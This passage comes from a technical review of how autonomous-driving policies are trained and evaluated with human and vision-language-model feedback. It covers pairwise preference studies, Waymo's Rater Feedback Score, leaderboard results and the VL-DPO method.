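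All four shifts are in the intended direction, so the clips changed the policy's style. But the 40-metre threshold came from the labels. The aggressive raters preferred lane changes that began within 40 metres in more than 85% of cases, and the conservative raters preferred those that began further away in more than 90%. A developer could have reproduced most of the labels with one line of code that rewards lane changes on the chosen side of 40 metres. The labels were useful for finding the threshold, but that probably didn't require 6,000 sets of clips.

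A reward model could still be better than such a rule, because a 40-metre gap is more dangerous at some speeds than at others. In the moving traffic, a car 40 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 72 km/h would hit it in 3 seconds at 120 km/h, but in 18 seconds at 80 km/h. The LSTM received both vehicles' speeds, so it may have learned this difference. The evaluation can't show whether it did, because it measures only distance, and nobody asked the raters whether they liked how the finished policies drove.

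The study also reveals little about safety. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, was meant to keep the car from hitting the vehicle ahead, so the aggressive policy could change lanes very late without learning when that becomes dangerous. The raters tended not to label clips with possible collisions, so the reward model had few examples of them. The second round of training also dropped the explicit collision penalty. The paper reports where the fine-tuned policies changed lanes but not how often they crashed.

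### Judging whole traffic scenes

People can also judge the traffic around the car. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, used human choices to make simulated road users behave more realistically. Their method, TrafficRLHF, doesn't train a driving policy, but a policy trained or tested in simulation depends on the quality of the simulated traffic.

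The researchers took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and used a traffic model called CTG to generate five versions of each. Annotators watched videos of all five and picked the most realistic one. Each pick produced four training pairs, one for each version the annotator rejected. If an annotator found none of them realistic, the recorded traffic was paired with each of the five versions and labelled as the preferred one. The 500 judgements therefore produced 2,000 to 2,500 pairs.

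By bringing in the recording, the "none" option anchors the reward scale to real traffic, which comparisons between generated clips alone can't do.

The reward model's accuracy soon levelled off and became more variable as the researchers added labels, possibly because of overfitting, so they used a version trained on only 200 samples. They fine-tuned CTG with it and ran 10-second closed-loop simulations in 100 other scenes. Fine-tuning reduced the average share of vehicles in a scene that collided or left the road from 27.1% to 5.4%. Fine-tuning with the same reward model also reduced this failure rate from 31% to 23% for a second traffic model and from 39% to 22% for a third, although people had judged only CTG's clips.

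In these simulations, the researchers also steered CTG away from collisions while it generated traffic. When they steered the vehicles towards set destinations instead, the failure rate fell only from 38.7% to 34.1%, and the vehicles' accelerations became less like those in real traffic.

The study doesn't compare the learned reward with a simple automatic penalty for collisions and road departures, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement required human judgement.

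In *Gen-Drive*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) used comparisons of generated scenes to train a driving policy. Their model generates 5-second futures for the car and the traffic around it, a reward model scores them, and the car follows the plan in the highest-scoring one. They collected 50 comparisons for each of 5,000 scenarios, or 250,000 in total. If a person needed ten minutes per comparison, the work would take about 42,000 hours.

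Software labelled these comparisons, although the paper sometimes describes them as human preferences. A program first measured how much the two plans differed and checked them for collisions and road departures. If those checks didn't determine which was better, the vision-language model GPT-4o picked the better scene. The paper doesn't say how many labels came from humans, if any, so Gen-Drive is evidence about learning from comparisons, not about human judgement.

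The researchers tested the policy in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The surrounding traffic didn't react to the car. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better. PDM is a rule-based driving score.

| Policy | Overall | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one plan | 82.6 | 91.6 | 84.4 |
| Original, best of 16 according to PDM | 80.9 | 92.5 | 85.9 |
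| Original, best of 16 according to the reward model | 85.1 | 93.7 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned with PDM, one plan | 85.5 | 94.6 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the reward model, one plan | 86.3 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the reward model, best of 16 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 91.2 | 97.0 | 92.7 |

The learned reward was better than the PDM score for choosing among plans. For fine-tuning, its advantage was less than one point overall and came from progress, while PDM did slightly better on collisions. A purely rule-based planner beat both, although Huang and colleagues point out that its designers optimised it for nuPlan's measures.

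The experiment also shows how a policy can learn to exploit a reward model. The overall score of the best-of-16 version rose to 87.5 after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, then fell to 84.6 after 1,500 and 81.2 after 2,000. By then the policy was worse than the original policy using the same method of choosing plans. To stop in time, a developer needs a test that doesn't depend on the reward model. The 87.5 is probably a little high, because it is the best of four stopping points on the same benchmark.

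### How far people agree about driving

None of these three studies reports how often two people would have chosen the same clip. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) measured this in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They made 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios and asked 65 online workers which of two drives through the same scenario was more reasonable. Workers qualified if they had driven at least 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

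Helou and colleagues combined all the answers for each pair into one crowd label. They then trained several models to predict that label from how badly each drive broke 14 driving rules, such as staying in lane or leaving enough room for pedestrians. The most accurate of the models reported in detail was a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees.

| Share of annotators who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
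|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93% |

People agreed strongly on nearly half of the pairs and split 70–30 or closer on about a fifth. The median annotator matched the crowd label 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the random forest. A reward model that agrees with people on 82% of such pairs is therefore about as good as another person, but some of its disagreements are real errors. The random forest was wrong on 7% of the pairs that people found easiest, or about 50 pairs.

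In one particularly serious error, the random forest ranked a drive that hit a pedestrian above one that hit a vehicle. A simpler linear model did the same, although 29 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. About 14% of the pairs included a collision, but in training this pair counted no more than one about leaving a little extra room.

Helou and colleagues also tested a "rulebook", in which experts had ranked the same 14 rules by importance without seeing the data. It matched the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare, and it always ranks avoiding pedestrians first. But its strict ranking caused other mistakes. In one pair, all 14 annotators preferred a drive that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle, but the rulebook ranked them the other way round.

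The comparisons also helped to improve the rules. In one pair, 33 of 34 people preferred a car that passed close to a pedestrian at low speed over one that passed further away at a much higher speed. The clearance rule had rated the slow car as worse, and this disagreement suggested that the required distance should depend more on speed. Finding such mistakes may take far fewer comparisons than training a reward model, and the corrected rule is easy to inspect.

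These figures may not apply to ordinary roads. The drives took place in sunny weather on two simple maps without traffic lights or bicycles, the other road users didn't react, and the videos sometimes didn't show clearly whether a collision had happened. The researchers also chose scenarios with difficult trade-offs. People would probably be more evenly split between two competent plans on a quiet road.

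### What disagreement does to the reward model

A 60–40 split among raters corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41. Developers lose that information if they keep only the majority's choice, because a narrow majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. The training loss on a 60–40 pair then keeps falling as the gap grows past 0.41. Even so, the models that Helou and colleagues trained on majority labels were generally less confident about pairs that divided raters, presumably because similar pairs had conflicting labels.

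Averaging preferences is a problem when people disagree because they want different things. In the lane-changing study, aggressive raters chose a late lane change about 85% of the time, and conservative raters about 10%. If the researchers had pooled equal numbers of labels from both groups, about 48% would have favoured the late change, and the reward model would have learned that the timing hardly matters, which neither group believed. Training a separate model for each group avoids this, but each model then gets only part of the data, and somebody has to decide which group's preferences each car should follow.

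Near-identical clips cause a different problem. When the person picks A, one training step changes the weights of a linear reward in proportion to

$$\big(1 - P(A \text{ preferred})\big)\,\big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big)$$

If the two clips have almost the same features, the second factor is close to zero, so even a random answer does little harm beyond wasting the rater's time. A large neural network is more vulnerable because it can fit random answers by exaggerating an irrelevant difference, such as a shadow or a passing car in the next lane. It may then apply the same preference to clips where that difference is larger.

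### Skipped comparisons

Raters in the lane-changing study could skip a pair if they found the clips equally good or couldn't compare them, and the researchers excluded all skipped pairs from the training data. This keeps out guesses, but it also discards useful judgments that two clips are equally good.

Suppose raters see 100 pairs in which car A leaves slightly more room than car B. They choose A 30 times and B 10 times, and skip 60 pairs because they see no real difference. A model trained on the remaining 40 learns that people prefer A 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. If each tie counted as half a vote for each clip, the figure would be 60% and the gap 0.41. Leaving out the ties makes the model overweight small differences.

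A rater may also skip a pair because both drives are terrible. A reward model could learn what to avoid from these clips, so a developer who discards them has to get that information elsewhere, usually from a rule. Separate buttons for "equally good", "both unacceptable" and "can't tell" would take the rater almost no extra effort. The "none" option in TrafficRLHF shows how to turn "both unacceptable" answers into training pairs.

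### Asking for a reason

To find out what decided each choice, Basu, Singhal and Dragan asked a second question after each comparison, about which feature was most responsible. They assumed that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

$$P(\text{feature } k) \;\propto\; e^{\,\beta\, w_k\, |\Phi_k(A) - \Phi_k(B)|}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people answer. In the earlier example, a cautious passenger would name clearance 86% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and a hurried one 14% of the time. If the person picks A and names clearance, the probabilities of the three types become 73%, 25% and 2%. One reason is then worth as much as a second comparison, and the person doesn't have to watch another pair of clips.

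In a test with 10 students, each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a reason, and the researchers learned one reward function from each set. The students then compared the resulting drives in 10 new situations and preferred the drive based on comparisons with reasons 74% of the time.

People also seemed to compare clips more reliably when they had to give a reason. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of their choices was 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 without. At those values, a person would pick the better of two clips whose rewards differ by 0.5 94% of the time with reasons and 69% without. But the algorithm had also selected different pairs for the two conditions. When it asked for reasons, the two clips differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare.

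Participants could skip the question about reasons if they weren't sure. With simulated users, the algorithm assigned a probability of 0.8 to roughly correct weights when skipping was allowed, up from 0.6 when it wasn't. When the algorithm also anticipated skips while choosing pairs, that probability fell to 0.23, which surprised the researchers.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses people's reasons for their preferences to help train a neural reward model. The vehicle is a simulated off-road robot that has to reach a goal without hitting stationary obstacles, so the experiment involves no traffic or road rules. People compared 350 pairs of runs and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the robot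 then trained on a mixture of the learned reward and an ordinary task reward.

The researchers also tried simple regularisation that penalises the reward model for large rewards and for sudden changes between steps. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred its path in blind comparisons. The first figure in each cell is for a human reward weighted at 0.1, and the second is for one weighted at 0.2.

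| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67%, 65% | 33%, 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73%, 68% | 65%, 67% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75%, 82% | 68%, 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78%, 73% | 67%, 80% |

Using people's reasons as well as their choices clearly worked better than using choices alone. But regularisation did at least as well without asking people anything, and adding reasons to it brought no consistent gain. With only four test scenes and three annotators, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

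Reasons may have helped more in the first study because the two studies use them differently. In Basu, Singhal and Dragan's method, naming clearance as a reason directly raises the probability of weights that favour clearance. Nayak and colleagues' network predicts the reasons through a separate output, which affects the reward only through the layers that the reason and reward outputs share. Basu, Singhal and Dragan's method requires features that people can name, and a policy that works from camera images has no ready-made list of such features.

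## Scoring trajectories on a scale

A score can show whether a drive was acceptable, which a choice between two drives can't, but only if scores mean the same thing across scenes and raters. The main public example is Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset. For each rare scene, trained raters scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. Researchers have since used the scores to test and train driving policies.

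### From a driving log to three scores

The procedure that Xu and colleagues describe starts from a 20-second recording of an unusual event:

1. Find the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond, such as the start of braking. The rater also writes down the reason for choosing it.
2. Generate candidates. A motion-prediction model produces up to 64 trajectories for the next 5 seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and typically takes the leftmost, middle and rightmost ones. This usually leaves fewer than 12.
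3. Pick three. One has to be right for the scene. The other two should behave differently and may be worse.
4. Deduct points. Each trajectory starts with 10. The rater takes off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Deductions add up, and the rater can take off more if a trajectory has several faults at once.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A trajectory that slows down smoothly and in time keeps its 10 points. One that brakes much harder than necessary and then hesitates loses 1 point for each fault and gets 8. One that reacts late and passes too close to the pedestrian loses 2 points for each fault and gets 6, or less if the rater thinks the two faults together deserve a larger deduction.

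Xu and colleagues treat a score of 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. The best trajectory in every scene scored at least 6, while many third-ranked ones scored lower. The dataset therefore includes driving that people judged bad, whereas the raters in the lane-changing study tended to leave such driving unlabelled.

The choice of moment makes the task somewhat easier for a policy. Xu and colleagues want the car to have started responding so that its earlier motion doesn't bias the result. But the policy receives the car's recent speed and acceleration as input, so it may get a hint that something requires braking. The scores are weak evidence of whether the policy would have noticed the hazard unaided.

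### Scoring a plan that no rater saw

A policy's plan rarely matches any of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) gives the plan the score of a nearby rated trajectory and lowers that score if the two aren't close enough.

The formula checks the plan's position at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular "trust region" around its position at those moments. For a trajectory that starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the region extends 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. It is longer than it is wide partly because distance is hard to judge from camera images, as Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* explains. At lower starting speeds $v$, all these limits shrink by a factor of

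$$\text{scale}(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{v - 1.4}{11 - 1.4}$$

down to a minimum of 0.5 below 1.4 m/s. If $s_i$ is the human score of trajectory $i$, $\Delta$ is the plan's distance from it and $\tau$ is the limit, both measured lengthwise (lng) and sideways (lat), then the plan's score at time $t$ is

$$s(t) = \max_i \; s_i \times 0.1^{\max\{d_i - 1,\; 0\}}, \qquad d_i = \max\left\{\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right\}$$

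Inside the region, $d_i$ is at most 1 and the plan gets the full human score. Outside it, the score drops by a factor of ten for each increase of 1 in $d_i$. The RFS is the average of $s(3)$ and $s(5)$, or 4 if the average is lower.

For a car travelling at 6.2 m/s, the scale is 0.75, so the lengthwise limit is 3 metres at 3 seconds and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. The raters gave 10 to a trajectory that slows down early behind a cyclist and 6 to one that slows down late. The policy's plan stays in line with both but is 4.5 metres ahead of the early-braking trajectory after 3 seconds. That is 1.5 times the limit, so the early-braking trajectory contributes $10 \times 0.1^{0.5} = 3.2$. But the plan is within the late-braking trajectory's region, so it gets 6. By 5 seconds it has dropped back to 1 metre ahead of the early-braking trajectory and gets 10. The RFS is the average of 6 and 10, which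 is 8.

No rater saw that plan or anything with quite the same shape. It lost 3.5 metres relative to the best trajectory in 2 seconds, so it must have braked harder than that trajectory did, but the formula doesn't account for how the car got from one position to the other.

Published versions of the formula also differ. The dataset paper uses the highest score from any of the three trajectories, whereas Waymo's challenge page uses the score from the closest one. If a plan at 3 seconds is 2.4 metres from the trajectory rated 10 and 1.2 metres from the one rated 6, it gets 10 under the first rule and 6 under the second. The paper applies the minimum of 4 after averaging, but *NTR* (2026), which presents a driving policy tested on the dataset, applies it to the score at each moment before averaging. A plan that scores 10 at 3 seconds and 1 at 5 seconds therefore gets 5.5 under the paper's method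 and 7 under *NTR*'s. Waymo scores all test entries itself, so these differences shouldn't affect the ranking, but they matter to a developer who implements the formula as a training reward.

### How policies score

RFS is only mildly related to ADE. An entry to Waymo's challenge called WayNet had one of the best ADEs, 2.8 metres, but one of the lower RFS results, while HMVLM did the reverse. Both measures use the raters' scores, since ADE on Waymo's leaderboard is the distance to the trajectory with the highest human score, but they treat distance differently. A plan that follows a trajectory with a score of 9, far from the highest-scored one, has a large ADE and an RFS of 9. A plan that strays slightly too far to one side can have a small ADE and a low RFS.

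Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard is still open to new entries. The table gives test results from papers published up to November 2026. Most come from the comparisons in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) and *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Policy | RFS | ADE over 5 seconds (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Q-adaptive guidance | 8.14 | – |
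| GGDriver | 8.11 | 2.68 |
| DriveMA | 8.08 | 2.66 |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.65 |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 |

The winner of the 2025 challenge, Poutine, has since fallen behind by only 0.15 points. Policies' scores span a narrower range than the full scale. On the validation scenes, *Poutine* reports 5.59 for a general vision-language model not trained on driving, and 8.13 for Waymo's recorded drives. The best policies therefore score about the same as the recorded driving. That doesn't mean they drive as well, because they only had to plan the manoeuvre, while the recorded car had to complete it.

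Small score differences between policies are also unreliable. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports a policy that beat RAP by 7.96 to 7.91 on the validation scenes but lost by 7.74 to 8.04 on the test scenes.

### Using the score as a reward

Because the formula can score any plan, a small set of human ratings can support a long training run. Poutine used the formula as the reward for GRPO, along with a small reward for writing the trajectory in the right format. The policy sampled 8 plans per scene, and the formula scored at least 64,000 plans during 2,000 updates, although people had rated fewer than 1,500 trajectories. Comparisons can't be reused this way without first training a reward model on them.

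The human ratings can account for only about 0.08 points of Poutine's 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA, because Poutine already scored 7.91 before reinforcement learning. The rest probably comes from differences in the earlier training. HMVLM, which used no reinforcement learning, also beat AutoVLA, with 7.74. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's lead to the human-rating reward, since AutoVLA used GRPO with ADE instead, but these scores don't support that explanation.

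Seo and Joa used the ratings more sparingly, leaving NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged and training only a small controller. Alpamayo writes down its reasoning and then builds a plan in 10 steps, and the controller sets how strongly the reasoning influences each step. On 120 rated scenes, Seo and Joa tried every available setting at one step, let the model finish the plan and scored the result. This showed how many points each setting gained or lost, which a choice between two finished plans wouldn't show.

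On 358 other rated scenes, the controller raised the average score from 8.24 to 8.30. Fine-tuning Alpamayo's planning network directly with the same kind of feedback lowered it to 8.19. A few hundred ratings may be enough to adjust a good policy but too few to retrain a large part of it safely.

GGDriver uses the scores to choose among plans. It learns from recorded driving to generate 64 candidate plans, and a second part of the network learns to predict each candidate's RFS. The car would follow the candidate with the highest predicted score. The choice of plan therefore depends on human ratings, although Sun, Li and colleagues describe the method as pure imitation learning.

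All three cases used the same measure for training and evaluation, so a policy could improve its score without driving better. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) documents a similar problem with a rule-based score. Reinforcement learning raised a planner's nuPlan score from 85.5 to 88.9 in non-reactive traffic, but its peak jerk also rose. RFS doesn't measure jerk, so it wouldn't reflect this side effect unless the change also moved the car away from the rated positions.

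### What a score of 8 means

The dataset paper contains a scoring rubric, the list of deductions above, although *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) objected that Waymo had published none, which made it unclear how a 7 differed from an 8. The rubric makes the scores easier to interpret, but each score can still stand for several kinds of driving.

A score of 8 can mean one traffic violation, one near miss, or unnecessary braking combined with slow progress. A policy trained on the total gets the same signal in each case, so a developer who wants to treat safety faults differently would need the separate deductions.

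The rubric is also too lenient about collisions. A trajectory that hits a pedestrian loses 2 points for a safety fault, the same as one that reacts late. With no other fault, it would score 8, well above the minimum for safe driving. The written rule lets raters deduct more at their discretion for several simultaneous faults, but not for one very serious fault. In practice, a collision often involves a late reaction too, and raters presumably don't give 8 to a trajectory that runs someone over, but this leaves the most important distinction on the scale to each rater's judgement.

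Most annotators in *The Reasonable Crowd* judged a drive that hit a pedestrian to be worse than one that hit a vehicle. Under Waymo's basic deductions, both drives would lose 2 points. Pairwise choices let raters show how much worse one fault is than another, whereas a points system requires someone to decide this in advance.

### Far from the rated trajectories

A plan's score can drop from the maximum to the minimum within 30 centimetres. In the example at 6.2 m/s, a plan can be up to 75 centimetres to one side of the best trajectory at 3 seconds and still get 10. At 1.05 metres, that trajectory contributes only 4. The extra 30 centimetres could make a safe plan dangerous, but on an empty road they may make no difference.

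The limits are also generous in places where precision matters. At the same speed, a plan can be 5.4 metres too far forward after 5 seconds without losing points at that moment. If the best trajectory stops 2 metres before a pedestrian crossing, a plan that stops 3 metres beyond the line can still get 10 for its final position. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) gives three real examples of poor plans with a perfect RFS. It also finds limited overlap between the half of the scenes with the lowest RFS and the cases in which people judged that the plan created an additional threat, so a low score doesn't reliably identify dangerous plans either.

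Three trajectories can't represent every reasonable response. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* reports that the best policy, RAP, had 70.7% of its plans inside a trust region on the validation scenes. For the other roughly 30%, the score reflects distance from the rated trajectories more than any human judgement of similar driving. One plan in Xu and colleagues' examples drove fast between a trajectory that stayed in its lane and one that changed lanes. It got the minimum score of 4, probably with good reason, but a sensible plan in an unrated gap would get the same score.

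During training, the minimum score also hides how bad a plan is. Swerving into a cyclist and choosing a safe route that no rater considered can both score 4. If all 8 sampled plans score 4, GRPO learns nothing from the scene. Under the paper's formula, even a close copy of a trajectory that raters scored 1 gets 4. The version on Waymo's challenge page applies the minimum only outside the trust regions, so a plan that copies the bad trajectory gets 1. But the policy can then gain 3 points by moving away from that trajectory in any direction, including a more dangerous one.

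Averaging also makes rare disasters hard to see. Suppose two policies both average 8.1, and one then starts making terrible plans, scored 4, in 1% of scenes. Its average drops by about 0.04 points, roughly the gap between neighbouring policies at the top of the table. A slight improvement in the other 99% of scenes would cancel out the drop.

### Judging with hindsight

Raters can move forwards through the recording to see how each trajectory would have fitted the traffic that followed. This helps them detect a collision that isn't obvious at the critical moment. It also gives them information the car didn't have.

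Suppose a recording shows a child standing at the kerb who never steps into the road. A trajectory that slows down a little loses a point if the rater considers the braking unnecessary, while one that keeps its speed loses nothing. Yet slowing down may have been the right decision at the time, because the child could have moved. A policy trained on many such scores could learn to ignore hazards that usually cause no harm. Raters could avoid this by judging whether braking is necessary before they see what happens next, and judging collisions afterwards.

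The recorded traffic also can't react, so a trajectory that merges in front of another car may appear to cause a crash that the driver behind would normally have prevented.

In a supplement to the dataset paper, Xu and colleagues checked how much the lack of reactions from other road users matters. They had a simulated car follow human-scored trajectories while other road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress, driving off the road and similar outcomes. The human scores agreed with these measurements on the best trajectory 82% of the time, compared with 51% for ADE, so the raters' rankings seem fairly robust to this limitation. The experiment doesn't test the trust regions, because the car followed trajectories that already had scores and no policy had to replan along the way. The automatic measurements are also an imperfect standard, since Waymo collected human scores partly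 because such rules fail in unusual scenes.

Xu and colleagues chose a test on recordings because realistic simulation of camera images was too expensive at the scale of the dataset.

### Scores, choices and yes-or-no answers

Suppose raters see two trajectories in each of three scenes, and 6 is the lowest acceptable score. The table shows what a developer learns from each kind of question.

| Scores | Which is better? | Is each one acceptable? |
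|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | The first | Both |
| 10 and 3 | The first | Only the first |
| 4 and 1 | The first | Neither |

The comparisons are identical in all three scenes, but the scores show that the second scene contains a serious mistake and that the policy needs a better option in the third. Three scores can also be turned into three pairwise comparisons later. VL-DPO, for example, used Waymo's ratings to evaluate preference training. Turning comparisons back into scores requires additional assumptions.

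Song and colleagues still chose comparisons for their own dataset. They argued that human scoring is expensive and that there is no widely accepted way to grade subtle trade-offs, such as leaving the lane slightly to get round a stopped vehicle. A rater can often see which of two such manoeuvres is better without knowing whether it deserves a 7 or an 8. Close cases can also be difficult to compare, and Song and colleagues discarded pairs that were too ambiguous, whereas a rater using scores can give both trajectories an 8.

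Raters may also use the scale differently. If a strict rater gives three trajectories 8, 6 and 4, and a lenient one gives them 10, 8 and 6, they rank the trajectories in the same order but disagree on whether the third is acceptable. Waymo's fixed deductions should reduce this problem, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often two raters gave the same score.

How much such differences matter depends on the training method. Suppose a policy samples four plans, two matching the best of those trajectories and two matching the worst. The lenient rater scores them 10, 10, 6 and 6, and the strict rater 8, 8, 4 and 4. GRPO compares each plan only with its own group, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in both cases. This removes the effect of strictness, but it also removes the information about absolute quality that made scores attractive. Scores of 10, 10, 9 and 9 would produce the same advantages,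 although all four plans are good. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation preserves the size of the differences but not the overall level.

A network that learns to predict each plan's score, such as GGDriver's, preserves the absolute level of the scores. A developer could therefore make the car slow down or switch to a backup system when every candidate plan has a low predicted score. A reward model trained only on comparisons within scenes couldn't trigger this response, because its zero point is arbitrary.

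A yes-or-no question also provides a zero point and is easier for the rater. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge whether recorded human driving was reasonable in its context and to explain briefly why. The recordings showed difficult moments in which human drivers had scored poorly under automatic rules. The 10,732 labelled segments produced 33,577 two-second windows, and people judged 15.3% of these to be failures. Because the driving had actually happened, the recordings included other road users' reactions, and raters didn't have to imagine an alternative.

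Such answers can separate acceptable driving from failures, but they can't rank two acceptable plans or distinguish a clumsy stop from a near miss. Sun, Xie and colleagues therefore combined these answers with pairwise choices when they trained their evaluator. Waymo's three scores per scene contain both kinds of information, but they require a longer procedure and a rubric that weights every fault correctly.

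## Replacing human judges with vision-language models

Waymo's public ratings cover three trajectories in each of a few hundred scenes, but a policy in training keeps producing plans that no rater saw. A vision-language model (VLM) can judge these new plans on demand. Gen-Drive used one to decide comparisons that its rules couldn't, and newer methods use a VLM to make all the preference labels or train one to act as a permanent judge.

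### Choosing one plan out of twelve

VL-DPO, developed at Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, with no extra training on driving. For each scene, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues follow five steps:

1. Sample 12 candidate trajectories from the policy.
2. Draw each one on its own top-down map with the roads and other road users, and combine the 12 maps into one picture.
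3. Give the VLM this picture, the view from the three front cameras (now and one, two, three and four seconds ago), the car's speed and the route command.
4. Have the VLM reason through the scene. It describes the road and the weather, lists the critical objects, relates them to each other, predicts what the moving ones will do, names the risks and recommends a manoeuvre. Then it picks a trajectory by number.
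5. Pair the chosen trajectory with each of the other 11, and train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

Unlike Waymo's raters, the VLM isn't shown what happened next, so hindsight can't bias its choice. But it has to predict how other road users will move, and a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong label.

The VLM's single pick determines all 11 labels. If it picks the third-best plan, 9 labels are right and 2 are wrong. If it picks the worst, all 11 are wrong. The judge can therefore be useful without finding the best plan, as long as its pick is usually in the better half. However, a plan nearly identical to the chosen one gets the same losing label as one that hits a parked car.

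### VLM choices compared with human ratings

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues tested several forms of feedback on the same policy. RFS is Waymo's human-rated scale from 0 to 10, and ADE is the distance in metres between the policy's trajectory and the one that people rated highest.

| Training added to the base model | RFS | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| VLM pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 |
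| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and VLM pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

In this experiment, the VLM was a useful addition to human ratings but a poor replacement for them. The full method gained 0.87 points, of which 0.55 came from imitating one human-rated trajectory per scene. VLM pairs alone gained 0.15 points and moved the plans further from the trajectories people liked best.

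Imitation with VLM pairs scored higher on RFS than imitation with human pairs. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that the policy learns more from 11 systematic comparisons per scene than from the 3 available from human ratings, which can also be noisy. But the VLM and the people also judged different trajectories. The VLM compared the policy's own plans, so its labels applied directly to the policy's mistakes, whereas people rated trajectories from a separate motion-prediction model. A fairer test would have people choose from the same 12 plans. The lower ADE with human pairs is less surprising, because those pairs favour the trajectory from which ADE measures distance.

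The VLM's picks averaged 7.30 on RFS, only 1% higher than the 7.23 for the policy's most probable plan. Choosing the most central of the 12 plans, which requires no judge, gave 7.29. The improvement was larger on ADE, which fell from 3.19 to 2.95 metres. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues point out that RFS does not increase with closeness once a plan is inside a trust region, so it may understate the improvement.

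Such small gains can still be useful for training. The average RFS of all 12 plans was 7.08, so the chosen plan beat the average rejected one by about 0.23 points. This signal is weak, but the 2,037 training scenes provide 11 pairs each, or 22,407 in total, and some of the random errors will cancel out.

VL-DPO's final score of 8.16 doesn't put it ahead of the policies on Waymo's public leaderboard. The VL-DPO policy also received maps, traffic-light states and the tracked movements of other road users from Waymo's proprietary systems.

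### Where the training ratings came from

Three rows of the table depend on human ratings for training, and every row depends on them for testing. Xu, Lin and colleagues released ratings for the 479 validation segments but not for the 2,037 training segments. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), which added descriptions of important objects to the same dataset, found 456 rated frames from 455 validation segments in its copy.

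Xu, Jerfel and colleagues nevertheless describe 2,037 training examples and 479 validation examples, and report results on "held-out" ratings. They don't explain where the training ratings came from. Waymo may have internal ratings for the training segments, since five of the six authors worked there and the project used other internal data. The researchers could also have split the validation segments.

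If the training and test sets shared any scenes, the scores in the last three rows would be too high. The result for VLM pairs alone is less at risk because that training needs no human ratings. An overlap would probably have helped the human pairs more than the VLM pairs, so it wouldn't easily explain why the VLM pairs scored higher on RFS. Outside researchers can't reproduce the imitation step on the official training split because that split has no public ratings.

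### Human driving fails the rules

Song and colleagues used a VLM for a different reason. They wanted a judge that could recognize when a driver has a good reason to break a rule. They first applied EPDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark's extended rule-based driving score, to recorded drives by trained human operators. A perfect drive scores 1, but the human drives averaged 0.92 on the training split and 0.90 on the test split.

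The operators scored almost perfectly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They lost most of their points on lane keeping and progress, which both averaged 0.87 on the test split. A drive gets 0 for lane keeping if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over 2 seconds, so an average of 0.87 means about 13% of the human drives failed. Progress is the distance covered as a share of what a rule-based planner would cover. If a driver slows down for a pedestrian and covers 12 metres where the planner would cover 20, the drive gets 0.6, even if slowing down was right.

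When Song and colleagues looked at scenes where human drivers got low rule-based scores, they often found sensible driving, such as moving over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle. But some low scores are deserved. In the similarly selected DriveJudge recordings, people judged about 15% of the windows to be real failures.

### Training a judge on the difficult cases

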